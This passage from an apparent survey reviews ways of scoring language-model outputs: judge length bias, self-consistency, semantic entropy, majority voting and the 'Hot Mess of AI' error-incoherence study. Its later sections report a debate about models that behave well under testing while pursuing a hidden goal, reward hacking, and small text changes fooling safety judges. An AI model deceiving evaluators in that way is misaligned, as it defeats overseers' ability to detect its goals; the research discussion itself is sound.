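The direction of a judge's length bias depends on the judge and the test, although researchers often describe judges as biased towards long answers. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined scores that rate a translation without a human reference. Some were learned metrics, which are models trained on human ratings of translations, and others were judges that list errors. When the researchers extended error-free translations from one short segment to five, without adding errors, all six scores in this test fell in every language pair.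 The learned metric MetricX-24 fell by 4 to 8 points on a 100-point scale, as much as it should fall for one or two minor translation errors.

MetricX-24 probably learned to associate length with mistakes because its training data contained few long translations without errors. Training it to predict errors per unit of length reduced the problem. A judge that lists errors could also penalize longer passages because they give it more chances to report false errors. If it wrongly reports an error in one of every five segments, a five-segment passage loses, on average, five times as many points to false errors as a single segment.

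In a second test, the researchers compared 1,759 pairs of translations of the same text, one shorter than the other. Two professional translators had judged each pair equal in quality, so an unbiased metric should rate the shorter one higher half the time. On average, the learned metrics did so 50% to 60% of the time, depending on the metric and the direction of translation. Two small judges stayed close to 50%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured longer translations, rating the shorter one higher only 41–42% of the time.

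A judge model can give longer passages lower scores but still give the wordier of two versions with the same content a higher score. Correcting every judge for an assumed preference for length would make some of them worse. It is safer to test each judge on padded and shortened versions of the outputs it will rate.

### The measurement-theory critique

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted language model judges before establishing what the judges' ratings measure. They challenge four assumptions behind this practice using measurement theory, a social science framework that separates reliability from validity. A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives similar results, and valid if it reflects the intended concept. For example, a judge that always rates Answer B as rigorous, whatever its content, is reliable but not valid.

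The first assumption is that a language model judge can stand in for human raters. Researchers usually support this by showing that the judge's ratings correlate with human ones, but this proves little if the human ratings are poor measures or if the judge and the raters were given different questions. For example, SummEval's annotators compared five summaries at once and rated fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies had judges rate one summary at a time or compare two, on scales such as 1–3 or 1–100. One study did not define fluency, and another used its own definition.

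The second assumption is that judges are capable evaluators. Besides the effects of position and mixed criteria, Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which recognizable names or a supposed majority opinion influenced judges. In one study of judges that screen for harmful content, small changes to the text led a judge to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. Models also have known weaknesses in mathematics and factual knowledge, which may limit how well they judge either.

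Language model judges make evaluation scalable, but scaling up also multiplies any systematic bias, such as the tendency of some judges to favour outputs from related models. The risk grows when developers use judges in training as well as testing.

The fourth is that judges are cheap. The critique points to costs that researchers tend to leave out, such as energy use and lost income for human raters. These costs matter when deciding whether to use judges, but they are not evidence that the ratings are wrong.

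The paper is an argument based on selected literature and reports no new experiment. Its case against the first assumption matters most here, because nearly all the evidence for judges consists of correlations with human ratings. Those correlations still have some value. Random errors in human ratings normally lower a correlation, so a high one suggests that the judge and the raters respond to something in common. The correlation alone can't show whether that is coherence, general quality or polish.

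### The defence of judges

Model judges agree well with people on some tasks. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a judge reached human-level agreement on summaries of medical records, and a review of 49 studies of automated assessment in which models such as GPT-4 often agreed closely with human evaluators. In their own study of five models, the judge's combined score for faithfulness, correctness and coherence put the same two models at the bottom as the combined human score did, though two random rankings would agree on the bottom two one time in ten. They sensibly recommend using judges to eliminate weak models before people compare the rest.

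The simulated reviewers also did reasonably well on human-written papers. In a preliminary test on 100 of them, Li and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.50 between the simulated and real reviewers' scores. The test left out papers with middling scores, so the correlation is probably higher than it would be for ordinary submissions.

People are also imperfect raters, so it is fairer to compare a judge with another person than with a perfect rater. In the interview study, the reliability of a single person's coherence rating was 0.49, which means two people's ratings would correlate at about 0.5. A judge whose ratings correlate at 0.5 with one person's would do about as well as a second rater.

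Human raters also mix criteria. One SummEval summary was accurate but clumsy and repetitive. Experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while online workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. In the study by Pham and colleagues, German readers' impressions of coherence, logic and precision also formed a single group. Raters may favour longer answers too, though the evidence for this is less direct. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which models trained on raters' preference data picked up that bias.

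These shared biases matter less when the score is meant to predict what readers will prefer than when it is meant to identify the correct answer. For example, an editor who wants to know which of two summaries readers will find clearer can use a judge that shares the readers' preferences.

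## Contradictions within an answer and agreement between answers

Answer A to the question about primes is "no" and Answer B is "yes", so a reader can tell without checking any arithmetic that at least one is wrong. A program can compute several scores based on this idea by searching for contradictions within one output, comparing repeated answers to the same question, or asking a model to evaluate its own earlier output.

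### Contradictions within one output

The program usually starts by splitting the output into short claims. It then gives pairs of claims to an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" entails "The Eiffel Tower opened in the 19th century", contradicts "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" and is neutral towards "The Eiffel Tower is made of iron". The score is the number of contradictory pairs, or their share of all pairs.

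Checking every pair of claims can produce many false positives. If the entailment model wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs, an answer with 40 claims and no contradictions would get about eight false positives across its 780 pairs. Skipping pairs with dissimilar embeddings, as in *Thomson*, reduces the number of false positives but can also miss real contradictions between differently worded claims.

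The number of contradictory pairs can differ from the number of errors. If one wrong date conflicts with three correct ones, there are three contradictory pairs but only one false claim. If three contradictory pairs share no claims, they contain at least three false claims. Answer B would pass this test despite its false sentence.

Testing pairs also misses contradictions that involve three or more claims. "Ana is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carla" and "Carla is older than Ana" can't all be true, although any two of them can. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, measured contradictions of this kind across a model's answers to related questions. They had models compare every pair in a set of objects, for example by date, and then looked for an order that fitted all the answers. If there is no such order, some answers have to go:

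inconsistency = smallest number of answers to drop / half the number of answers

The formula divides by half the number of answers because dropping half is always enough to remove every conflict. Every answer fits either a given order or its reverse, so one of the two conflicts with at most half of the answers.

Suppose a model compares four people's birth dates, judging each of the six pairs in both directions. Eleven answers fit the order A, B, C, D, but one puts D before A. Dropping that answer restores consistency, so the score is 1/6, or 17%. At least one of the twelve answers must be wrong, because the true order contains no contradictions. For large sets, finding the smallest number of answers to drop takes too long, so Lin and colleagues use an approximation that may overstate it.

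None of the 12 models tested was consistent on every task. For 20 items from ancient history, inconsistency was 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 57.1% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Many models made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. A model that always ignored the minus sign would reverse the order from west to east, so all its comparisons would be wrong, but its inconsistency would be zero. Lin and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary model that consistently places every country at the North Pole.

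In some of their other tests, the researchers put enough information in the prompt to determine every answer, then counted the wrong answers. The result is an ordinary error rate, though they called it inconsistency. For example, DeepSeek-R1's 9.8% on a family tree is the share of relationships it got wrong.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another way to look for contradictions is to ask a model the same question repeatedly. Suppose the question has one right answer, and the model answers X six times, Y three times and Z once. The simplest score is the share of the most common answer, which is 0.6.

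SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares one output with further samples. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) use a version that scores the output by the fraction of samples that contradict it. Compared with the ten samples above, the answer X would score 0.4, Y would score 0.7 and Z would score 0.9. A higher score is a stronger sign that the output is wrong.

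Semantic entropy, from a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. The program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "1889" and "It opened in 1889" count as one answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

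where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. For the ten answers, this gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30.

Semantic entropy is 0.90 whether the user received X, Y or Z, because it describes all the model's answers to the question together. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes uncertainty, a property of the question, from confidence, a property of a single answer. SelfCheckGPT is therefore more informative for a user deciding whether to trust the answer Z.

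All these scores depend on the sampling settings. Most models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature 0 the answers are nearly always identical, so the entropy is close to 0 even if the model gives similar probabilities to many different answers. The maximum entropy also grows with the number of samples, so two entropies are comparable only if the temperature and the number of samples are the same.

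Long outputs need a different procedure because two good reports on the same subject rarely contain exactly the same claims. Neither entails the other, so ten reports would probably form ten groups. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) therefore scores one claim at a time. An entailment model labels each of 25 resampled outputs as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and the score is the entropy of these labels. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, this method can't distinguish a claim that all 25 outputs support from one that they all contradict, because the entropy is 0 in both cases.

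### What agreement proves

If a question has exactly one right answer, at most one group of answers can be right. With n answers and m in the largest group, at least n − m are therefore wrong. In the example, at least four of the ten answers are wrong. The number is four if X is right, seven if Y is right, nine if Z is right and ten if the right answer is something else.

This minimum is zero for ten identical answers, even if all ten are wrong. Consistency therefore does not prove that an answer is correct, although inconsistency does prove that there is an error.

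Differences between answers prove that at least one is wrong only if the answers contradict each other. If a user asks for an example of a prime number, ten different answers may all be right. The program must also group the answers accurately, since an entailment model that fails to recognise a paraphrase will count two answers with the same meaning as different.

### When majority voting helps

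Majority voting, also called self-consistency decoding, samples several answers and returns the most common one. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues that found this method improved performance. That finding is compatible with the argument above, because voting can raise the average number of right answers without proving that any one of them is right.

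Voting, or taking the most common answer from several runs, selects the model's more likely answer more often than a single run does, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a question has only two possible answers. If each run has a 60% chance of giving the right one, the most common of 11 answers is right 75% of the time. If each run has a 40% chance, the most common answer is right 25% of the time.

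The benefit of voting therefore depends on the mix of questions. If 70% of the questions are of the easier kind and 30% are of the harder kind, a single answer is right 54% of the time and a vote among 11 answers is right 60% of the time. If half are of each kind, both methods are right 50% of the time.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each, a vote over many samples will nearly always pick the right one. Voting helps most when errors vary from run to run, and it can't correct an error that is the model's most common answer. It also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so it doesn't suit essays.

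### How well sampling-based scores detect errors

Researchers usually test how well these scores detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model. The table shows AUROC, the chance that a score flags a random wrong answer more strongly than a random correct one. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests two older 7-billion-parameter models on four question sets. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports results for several models, including three with 3 to 4 billion parameters, on general and medical questions. Mittal and Mittal test two 3-billion-parameter models compressed to run on phones and laptops. *BEACON* (2026) compares both methods with a detector that combines 31 measurements.

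| Study | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0.77–0.86 | 0.61–0.75 | Word overlap between samples: 0.62–0.79 |
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* | 0.65–0.88 | not tested | Probability of the answer (Llama 3.2 3B only): 0.66–0.69 |
| Mittal and Mittal | 0.69 and 0.89 | 0.72 and 0.86 | Word overlap with samples: 0.84 and 0.87 |
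| *BEACON* | 0.60 | 0.58 | 31 measurements combined, best run: 0.82 |

Semantic entropy helps predict whether an answer is correct, but how much it helps depends on the questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, its AUROC was 0.88 on trivia questions from TriviaQA, 0.74 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on a set of medical questions. The model answered 64%, 48% and 22% of these correctly, respectively. The probability the model assigned to its answer, which takes only one run to compute, was a much worse predictor than semantic entropy on trivia (0.66) but equally good on the medical set (0.69).

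In Mittal and Mittal's results, word overlap was the best detector for Llama but third for Qwen, and semantic entropy was the worst for Llama but the best for Qwen. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.80, but with only four detectors, a third of all possible orders give a correlation at least this far from zero.

The figures also rest on just 12 correct answers by Llama and 5 by Qwen, out of 200 each. Llama's accuracy of 6% is surprisingly low, since a model of the same name and size scored 64% on the same set of trivia questions in the other study. Compression alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so there may be a fault in the prompts or the marking. The study therefore doesn't establish that the ranking reverses.

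On a second question set, TruthfulQA, all four detectors were close to chance, at 0.46 to 0.59. Mittal and Mittal blame the automatic marking, which rated about 60% of the answers as correct, when published results for similar models are below 30%. This explanation is reasonable, but the questions themselves may also contribute. Many of them invite a popular misconception, and sampling can't reveal an error that a model repeats on every run.

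*HalluScan* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for agreement among five samples, measured on 600 outputs. On small models, semantic entropy was higher for correct answers than for hallucinations, the reverse of what was expected, because the correct answers varied more. The researchers corrected for this by reversing the score, which a user couldn't do without knowing which answers are correct.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation, often 5 to 10 times as much as a single answer, according to Gao and colleagues. They made it about two to three times faster by reusing computations when several answers begin with the same words, with almost no change in average AUROC.

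### Errors that a model repeats

According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), semantic entropy can detect only confabulations, which are hallucinations where the made-up answer tends to change from run to run. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues studied the remaining errors. They called an error self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning.

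Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The low figures follow largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. Sixteen answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, the minimum, so the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.5 if the detector had used the same samples as the definition.

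How often such errors occur is therefore more informative. Tan and colleagues counted them for nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If newer models follow this pattern, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of their errors. The study covers only the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, which are now old, so the pattern needs checking on current models.

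A different model may help, because it often makes different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Part of this difference may reflect the larger model's greater knowledge.

Tan and colleagues used this to build a better detector. They trained small classifiers on the hidden states of the model that wrote an answer to predict whether the answer was correct. They then added the hidden states of a second model as it processed the same answer. Adding the second model's hidden states raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when they trained and tested on the same set of questions. The method requires access to both models' hidden states and answers already marked as right or wrong.

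### A model's evaluation of its own output

Asking a model whether its own answer is correct can detect errors slightly better than checking whether its sampled answers agree. In *HalluScan*, models' ratings of their own confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for agreement among samples. Tan and colleagues asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as the score. The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 for errors that varied across samples and 0.53 to 0.75 for errors that stayed the same, so self-evaluation detected some errors that semantic entropy missed. But on medical questions, Ermilova and colleagues found no correlation between small models' self-assessments and correctness.

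Mancoridis and Hitzig measured something else, namely whether a model's evaluation of an output agrees with the instructions it followed when it wrote that output. They presented the study at a machine learning conference in 2026. It covers ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 12 tests:

- Two tests change a multiple-choice question. In one, the model rewrites the question so that none of the original options is right, adds "none of the above" and then solves the new question.
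- Four tests concern explanations. In one, the model writes a correct answer with a deliberately flawed explanation and then judges whether the explanation is flawed.
- Six tests concern concepts. In one, the model lists examples of a concept and then judges whether they are all valid.

The questions came from five benchmarks. Each model named the concept behind each question, which produced 491 concepts and 3,951 test results. None of the tests needs an answer key for the new output, but the researchers excluded multiple-choice questions that the model had originally answered wrongly and cases where it refused to write a flawed explanation.

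Guessing produces different rates of agreement in different tests, so the researchers corrected the scores for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. Chance agreement is 1/2 for the ten yes-or-no tests, and 1/5 and 1/4 for the two multiple-choice tests. If a model's answers agree 75% of the time on a yes-or-no test, its score is 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.91, for recognising that a list contained a wrong attribute, to −0.08, for recognising that an explanation was incomplete. The results were fairly stable, because when the researchers repeated 200 tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs gave the most common result.

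### Self-consistency and clinical mistakes

The researchers then compared self-consistency with a set of 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in medical conversations, such as failing to ask enough about a patient's fainting episode. The dataset shows whether each model makes the same mistake in a newly written version of the scenario.

This part of the study uses 49 medical concepts, such as seizures and bleeding risk, rather than the 491. For each model on each concept, the researchers calculated the share of related mistakes that the model reproduced, its self-consistency and its accuracy on standard medical exam questions. A mistake that involved several concepts counted fractionally towards each.

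There were 440 pairs. The researchers fitted a fractional logit model, a form of regression for outcomes between 0 and 1:

log-odds of reproducing a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × self-consistency

The estimate for β₂ was 1.116, so more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes at the same exam accuracy. An increase of 0.2 in self-consistency multiplies the odds of reproducing a mistake by exp(0.2 × 1.116), or 1.25, which would raise a 40% rate of reproduced mistakes to about 45%.

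The strength of the evidence depends on which similarities between results the analysis allows for. If it allows only for those between results on the same concept, the p-value is below one in a million. But results from the same model also resemble one another, so the 440 pairs are not independent observations. Two-way clustering, which allows for both kinds of similarity, gives a p-value of 0.036 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 2.16.

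The link almost disappeared when the researchers compared concepts within each model, with the coefficient falling to 0.147 (p = 0.66). Knowing that a model is more self-consistent about seizures than about bleeding risk doesn't help predict which of the two it will make more mistakes on. The confidence interval runs from about −0.51 to 0.80, so a moderate relation in either direction is still possible. Each pair's self-consistency also seems to rest on only one result per test, which adds a lot of random error and tends to hide a relation.

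The evidence for a link therefore comes from differences between very few models. One appendix gives the number as ten, but another reports that the researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro from the clinical part. The analysis used 440 pairs, and nine models with 49 concepts would make 441, so nine seems more likely. With so few models, the result may look more certain than it is, even with two-way clustering.

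The result also depends heavily on one test, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges whether the explanation is incomplete. Without this test, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Leaving out any one of three other tests also raises the p-value above 0.05, though only to between 0.056 and 0.081.

Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest that this test resembles a common clinical mistake, in which a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a safety warning. However, a high score means that the model identified the explanation as incomplete, which should help it avoid such omissions. The example in the test's prompt is also faulty. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation labelled incomplete is "11 is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3". That sentence rules out the other three options,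 so it is a complete reason for choosing 11. A model that correctly judged it complete would lose points for inconsistency.

A tendency to say yes could also raise the scores. "Yes" is the consistent answer in all ten yes-or-no tests, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score on them without evaluating anything. The researchers acknowledge that they have not separated this tendency from real self-consistency. Adding versions of the tests where the consistent answer is "no" would help separate the two.

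The study is also observational, and the models differ in age, developer, training and style, any of which could affect both self-consistency and clinical mistakes. It therefore doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe, or that self-consistent models are generally worse at medicine. But the models that scored higher on self-consistency did no better on these mistakes and may have done worse, so buyers have good reason not to treat a high score as evidence of clinical reliability.

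## Incoherence measured as the random part of error

A model repeats some errors on every run and makes others only now and then. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what share of a model's total error varies from run to run. They called this share "incoherence" in January 2026 and "error-incoherence" in a later revision. It does not measure how well the sentences of a text connect. The researchers, several of them from the AI company Anthropic or its fellowship programme, wanted to know whether powerful AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended or by acting unpredictably, like a "hot mess".

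### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and four runs of a model give 10, 12, 12 and 14. The average answer is 12, so the bias is 2 and the squared bias is 4. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average, which is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. The average squared distance from the right answer is (0 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 6, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

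This is true for any set of answers. Let f be the answer on one run, m the average over all runs and y the right answer. Since f − y = (f − m) + (m − y),

(f − y)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Averaging over the runs removes the middle term, because m − y is the same on every run and f − m averages to zero. What remains is

error = variance + bias²

error-incoherence = variance / error

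In the example, error-incoherence is 2/6, or 0.33. A value of 0 means the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 means its average answer is exactly right and all the error is random variation. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so questions with large errors count for more.

Statisticians usually apply this decomposition to models trained several times on different data. Here a single trained model answers the same question repeatedly. Its answers vary because it chooses tokens randomly and, in the multiple-choice tests, because the sample questions in the prompt change.

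The ratio describes the make-up of the error and leaves out its size, as two invented models show:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Model Q scores as far more coherent, but its error is two and a half times as large. Improving a model can also make its score look worse. If P's developer reduced the squared bias to 0.01, the error would fall to 0.13 and error-incoherence would rise to 0.92.

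### Multiple-choice answers

Letters such as A and B have no average, so the program turns each answer into a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. The same decomposition then applies to the lists, and the total error is called the Brier score. In the earlier example of ten answers, the model chose X six times, Y three times and Z once, so the average list is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the variance is 0.54. If X is right, the squared bias is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, and error-incoherence is 0.54/0.80, or 0.68. It is 0.39 if Y is right and 0.30 if Z is right. Error-incoherence, unlike the entropy of the answers, requires an answer key.

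The main results use another version, based on probabilities. Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini stated how likely each option was to be correct, and the error on one run is −ln f(correct), where f(correct) is the probability the model gave the right option. The decomposition is

average of −ln f(correct) = −ln f̄(correct) + average of Σ f̄(c) ln(f̄(c)/f(c))

The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. The sum runs over the options c, and f̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities from all runs, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on one run and 0.1 on another. Then f̄ is 0.5 for each option, the bias is 0.69, the average error is 1.20 and the variance is 0.51, so error-incoherence is 0.42.

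Marking answers only as right or wrong doesn't produce a usable ratio. Variation adds to the error when the most common answer is right but can reduce it when the most common answer is wrong, so variances can't be added across questions.

A model that guesses blindly among four options scores 0.5 on the Brier version, although Hägele and colleagues' blog post describes a score of 1 as meaning that errors are random. The score is lower because the model's average list is far from the right answer. On the probability version, the same model scores about 0.93 with the tiny constant that the researchers add to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The level of the score therefore means little by itself. The trends are more trustworthy because they were similar in both versions.

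### Longer reasoning

The study used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025 but are now old. Each model usually answered every question at least 30 times. The tasks were:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.
- SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 software problems. The score uses a list of the automatic tests that the model's code passed on each run.
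- Questions about the model's own attitudes to safety, such as whether it would object to being disconnected.

For a single software test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If the code passes on 90% of runs, the error is 0.10 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the average pass rate, weighted by how often the model fails each test. A high value means that most failures are on tests the model usually passes.

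Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's average reasoning length, or by its average number of actions for software problems, and split them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length for all the models and tasks in this comparison. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. The safety questions without answer options have no agreed right answer, so the researchers measured only the variance of the answers' embeddings. This variance also generally rose with length.

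Models reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty may explain the trend. Splitting each question's answers at the median reasoning length controls for this. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

This comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes more scattered errors. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that a short argument may be able to support fewer of the options than a long one. Suppose the short answers to a question are half A, which is right, and half B, and the long answers are half A, a quarter B and a quarter C. Accuracy is 50% in both groups, but error-incoherence on the Brier version rises from 0.50 to 0.63. The question would then be the cause of this rise, whatever model answered it.

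An early mistake could also affect both the length of the reasoning and the kind of error. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values distort their estimates, found that longer reasoning went with lower bias for Claude Opus 4.7 on eight of nine estimation questions. But most models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on what the paper calls the "bad" side of a threshold, so it warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias.

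The best evidence on causation comes from experiments in which the researchers set the reasoning budget. They used the low, medium and high settings of o3-mini and o4-mini, and budgets from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to go back and correct itself. As a rough measure of such corrections, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive relation on MMLU.

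There is therefore good evidence that length correlates with scattered errors, but not that longer reasoning makes errors more scattered. Two other studies make the correlation more credible. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that as outputs got longer, the accuracy of the most common answer kept rising while that of single answers levelled off or fell, as would be expected if answers scattered more widely around the right one. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) offers a possible explanation for tasks with many actions, which is that small random errors in choosing tools build up over a run. It also reports that on one benchmark, 22.5% of model-task pairs succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

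### Averaging several answers

Averaging independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. With four answers, model P's variance drops from 0.12 to 0.03, its error from 0.16 to 0.07 and its error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43. Averaging helps model Q little, since even 32 answers would only reduce its error from 0.40 to 0.36.

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA. They used 320 answers to each question, averaged up to 32 at a time, and found that the variance fell as the formula predicts. Error-incoherence can therefore help someone decide whether repeated runs are worthwhile, because it measures the share of error that averaging could remove. Averaging is less practical when a model acts in the world, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone for a second attempt.

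### Larger models

According to the abstract, larger, more capable models are more incoherent "in several settings". The evidence for this is mixed. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions and higher on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence also tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

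In the essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions, and dismisses the rising trends for Qwen3 as noise. Sohl-Dickstein, a senior researcher on the paper, replied that the overall balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings show a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence.

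Those two settings, a survey and an artificial task, both provide weak evidence about language models in use. In the survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the second group was judging how well a single, consistent set of goals explains something's behaviour, which is different from the share of error due to variance.

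For the artificial task, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models got larger. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability and is not evidence of wrong goals. The variance also had a different source than in the other experiments. The models always chose the most likely token, so repeating a run from the same point would have given the same result. Their results varied because they started from 4,096 different points.

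The claim that larger models are often more incoherent is therefore poorly supported. The data fit better with the weaker claim that making a model larger does not reliably reduce the random share of its errors, and the revised blog post describes the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent. In the earlier study by Tan and colleagues, larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. This agrees with the results on easy questions but conflicts with those on the hardest.

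### What the results imply about misaligned AI

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They conclude that it becomes relatively more important to research badly chosen training goals and reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

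They acknowledge that they did not test why error-incoherence rises with length, and that their results don't cover hidden or open-ended goals, because bias and variance can only be measured against a known target. They also believe the training goals for their tasks were essentially right. If developers trained a capable model towards the wrong goal, bias could come to dominate its errors.

RobertM mainly objects that the ratio differs from what people usually mean by coherence. A broken model that answers B to every question counts as perfectly coherent by this definition, although it pursues no goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, but RobertM sees no reason to rule out that it would pursue goals against people's interests.

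Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model. He also apologized for the blog post, calling parts of it sloppy, and the team revised it to make clear that the score covers only the make-up of errors. Another team member had suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. But Sohl-Dickstein defended the inference about misalignment. He thinks the model with tiny bias would be much better to have, because any unintended goal would change from run to run. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

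Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM disagree most about a model that behaves well during tests but intends to pursue a different goal later. Sohl-Dickstein argues that such a model would be measured as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the tests include situations in which the model acts on its goal. RobertM notes that the model could look friendly and merely incoherent during measurement. RobertM's critique is stronger here, because low bias on science questions and software problems is little evidence about behaviour that those tasks don't elicit.

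The single ratio also does not show what caused a failure. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes losing track of early information, failing to look for information, and having faulty values. It proposes repeating the failed tasks with the relevant information inserted just before the decision. If the model then succeeds, it had probably lost track of that information. Nobody has yet reported results from this test.

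Systematic errors also remain common in some difficult tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 8,000 runs by four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its 36 hard questions gave 144 combinations of model and question. In 61 of these, the model acted consistently across runs, and in 52 of those 61 its answers were wrong. The paper defined hard questions as those with low average accuracy, so a high failure rate was expected. But the 52 consistent failures are still more than a third of all 144 combinations, and averaging more runs would not have corrected them.

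## Scoring reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. The studies of error-incoherence used little more than the trace's length. Other scores also depend on what the model does in the trace, such as how often it re-checks its work or gives up on an approach. Most of them start by dividing the trace into steps.

### Cutting a trace into steps and drawing the graph

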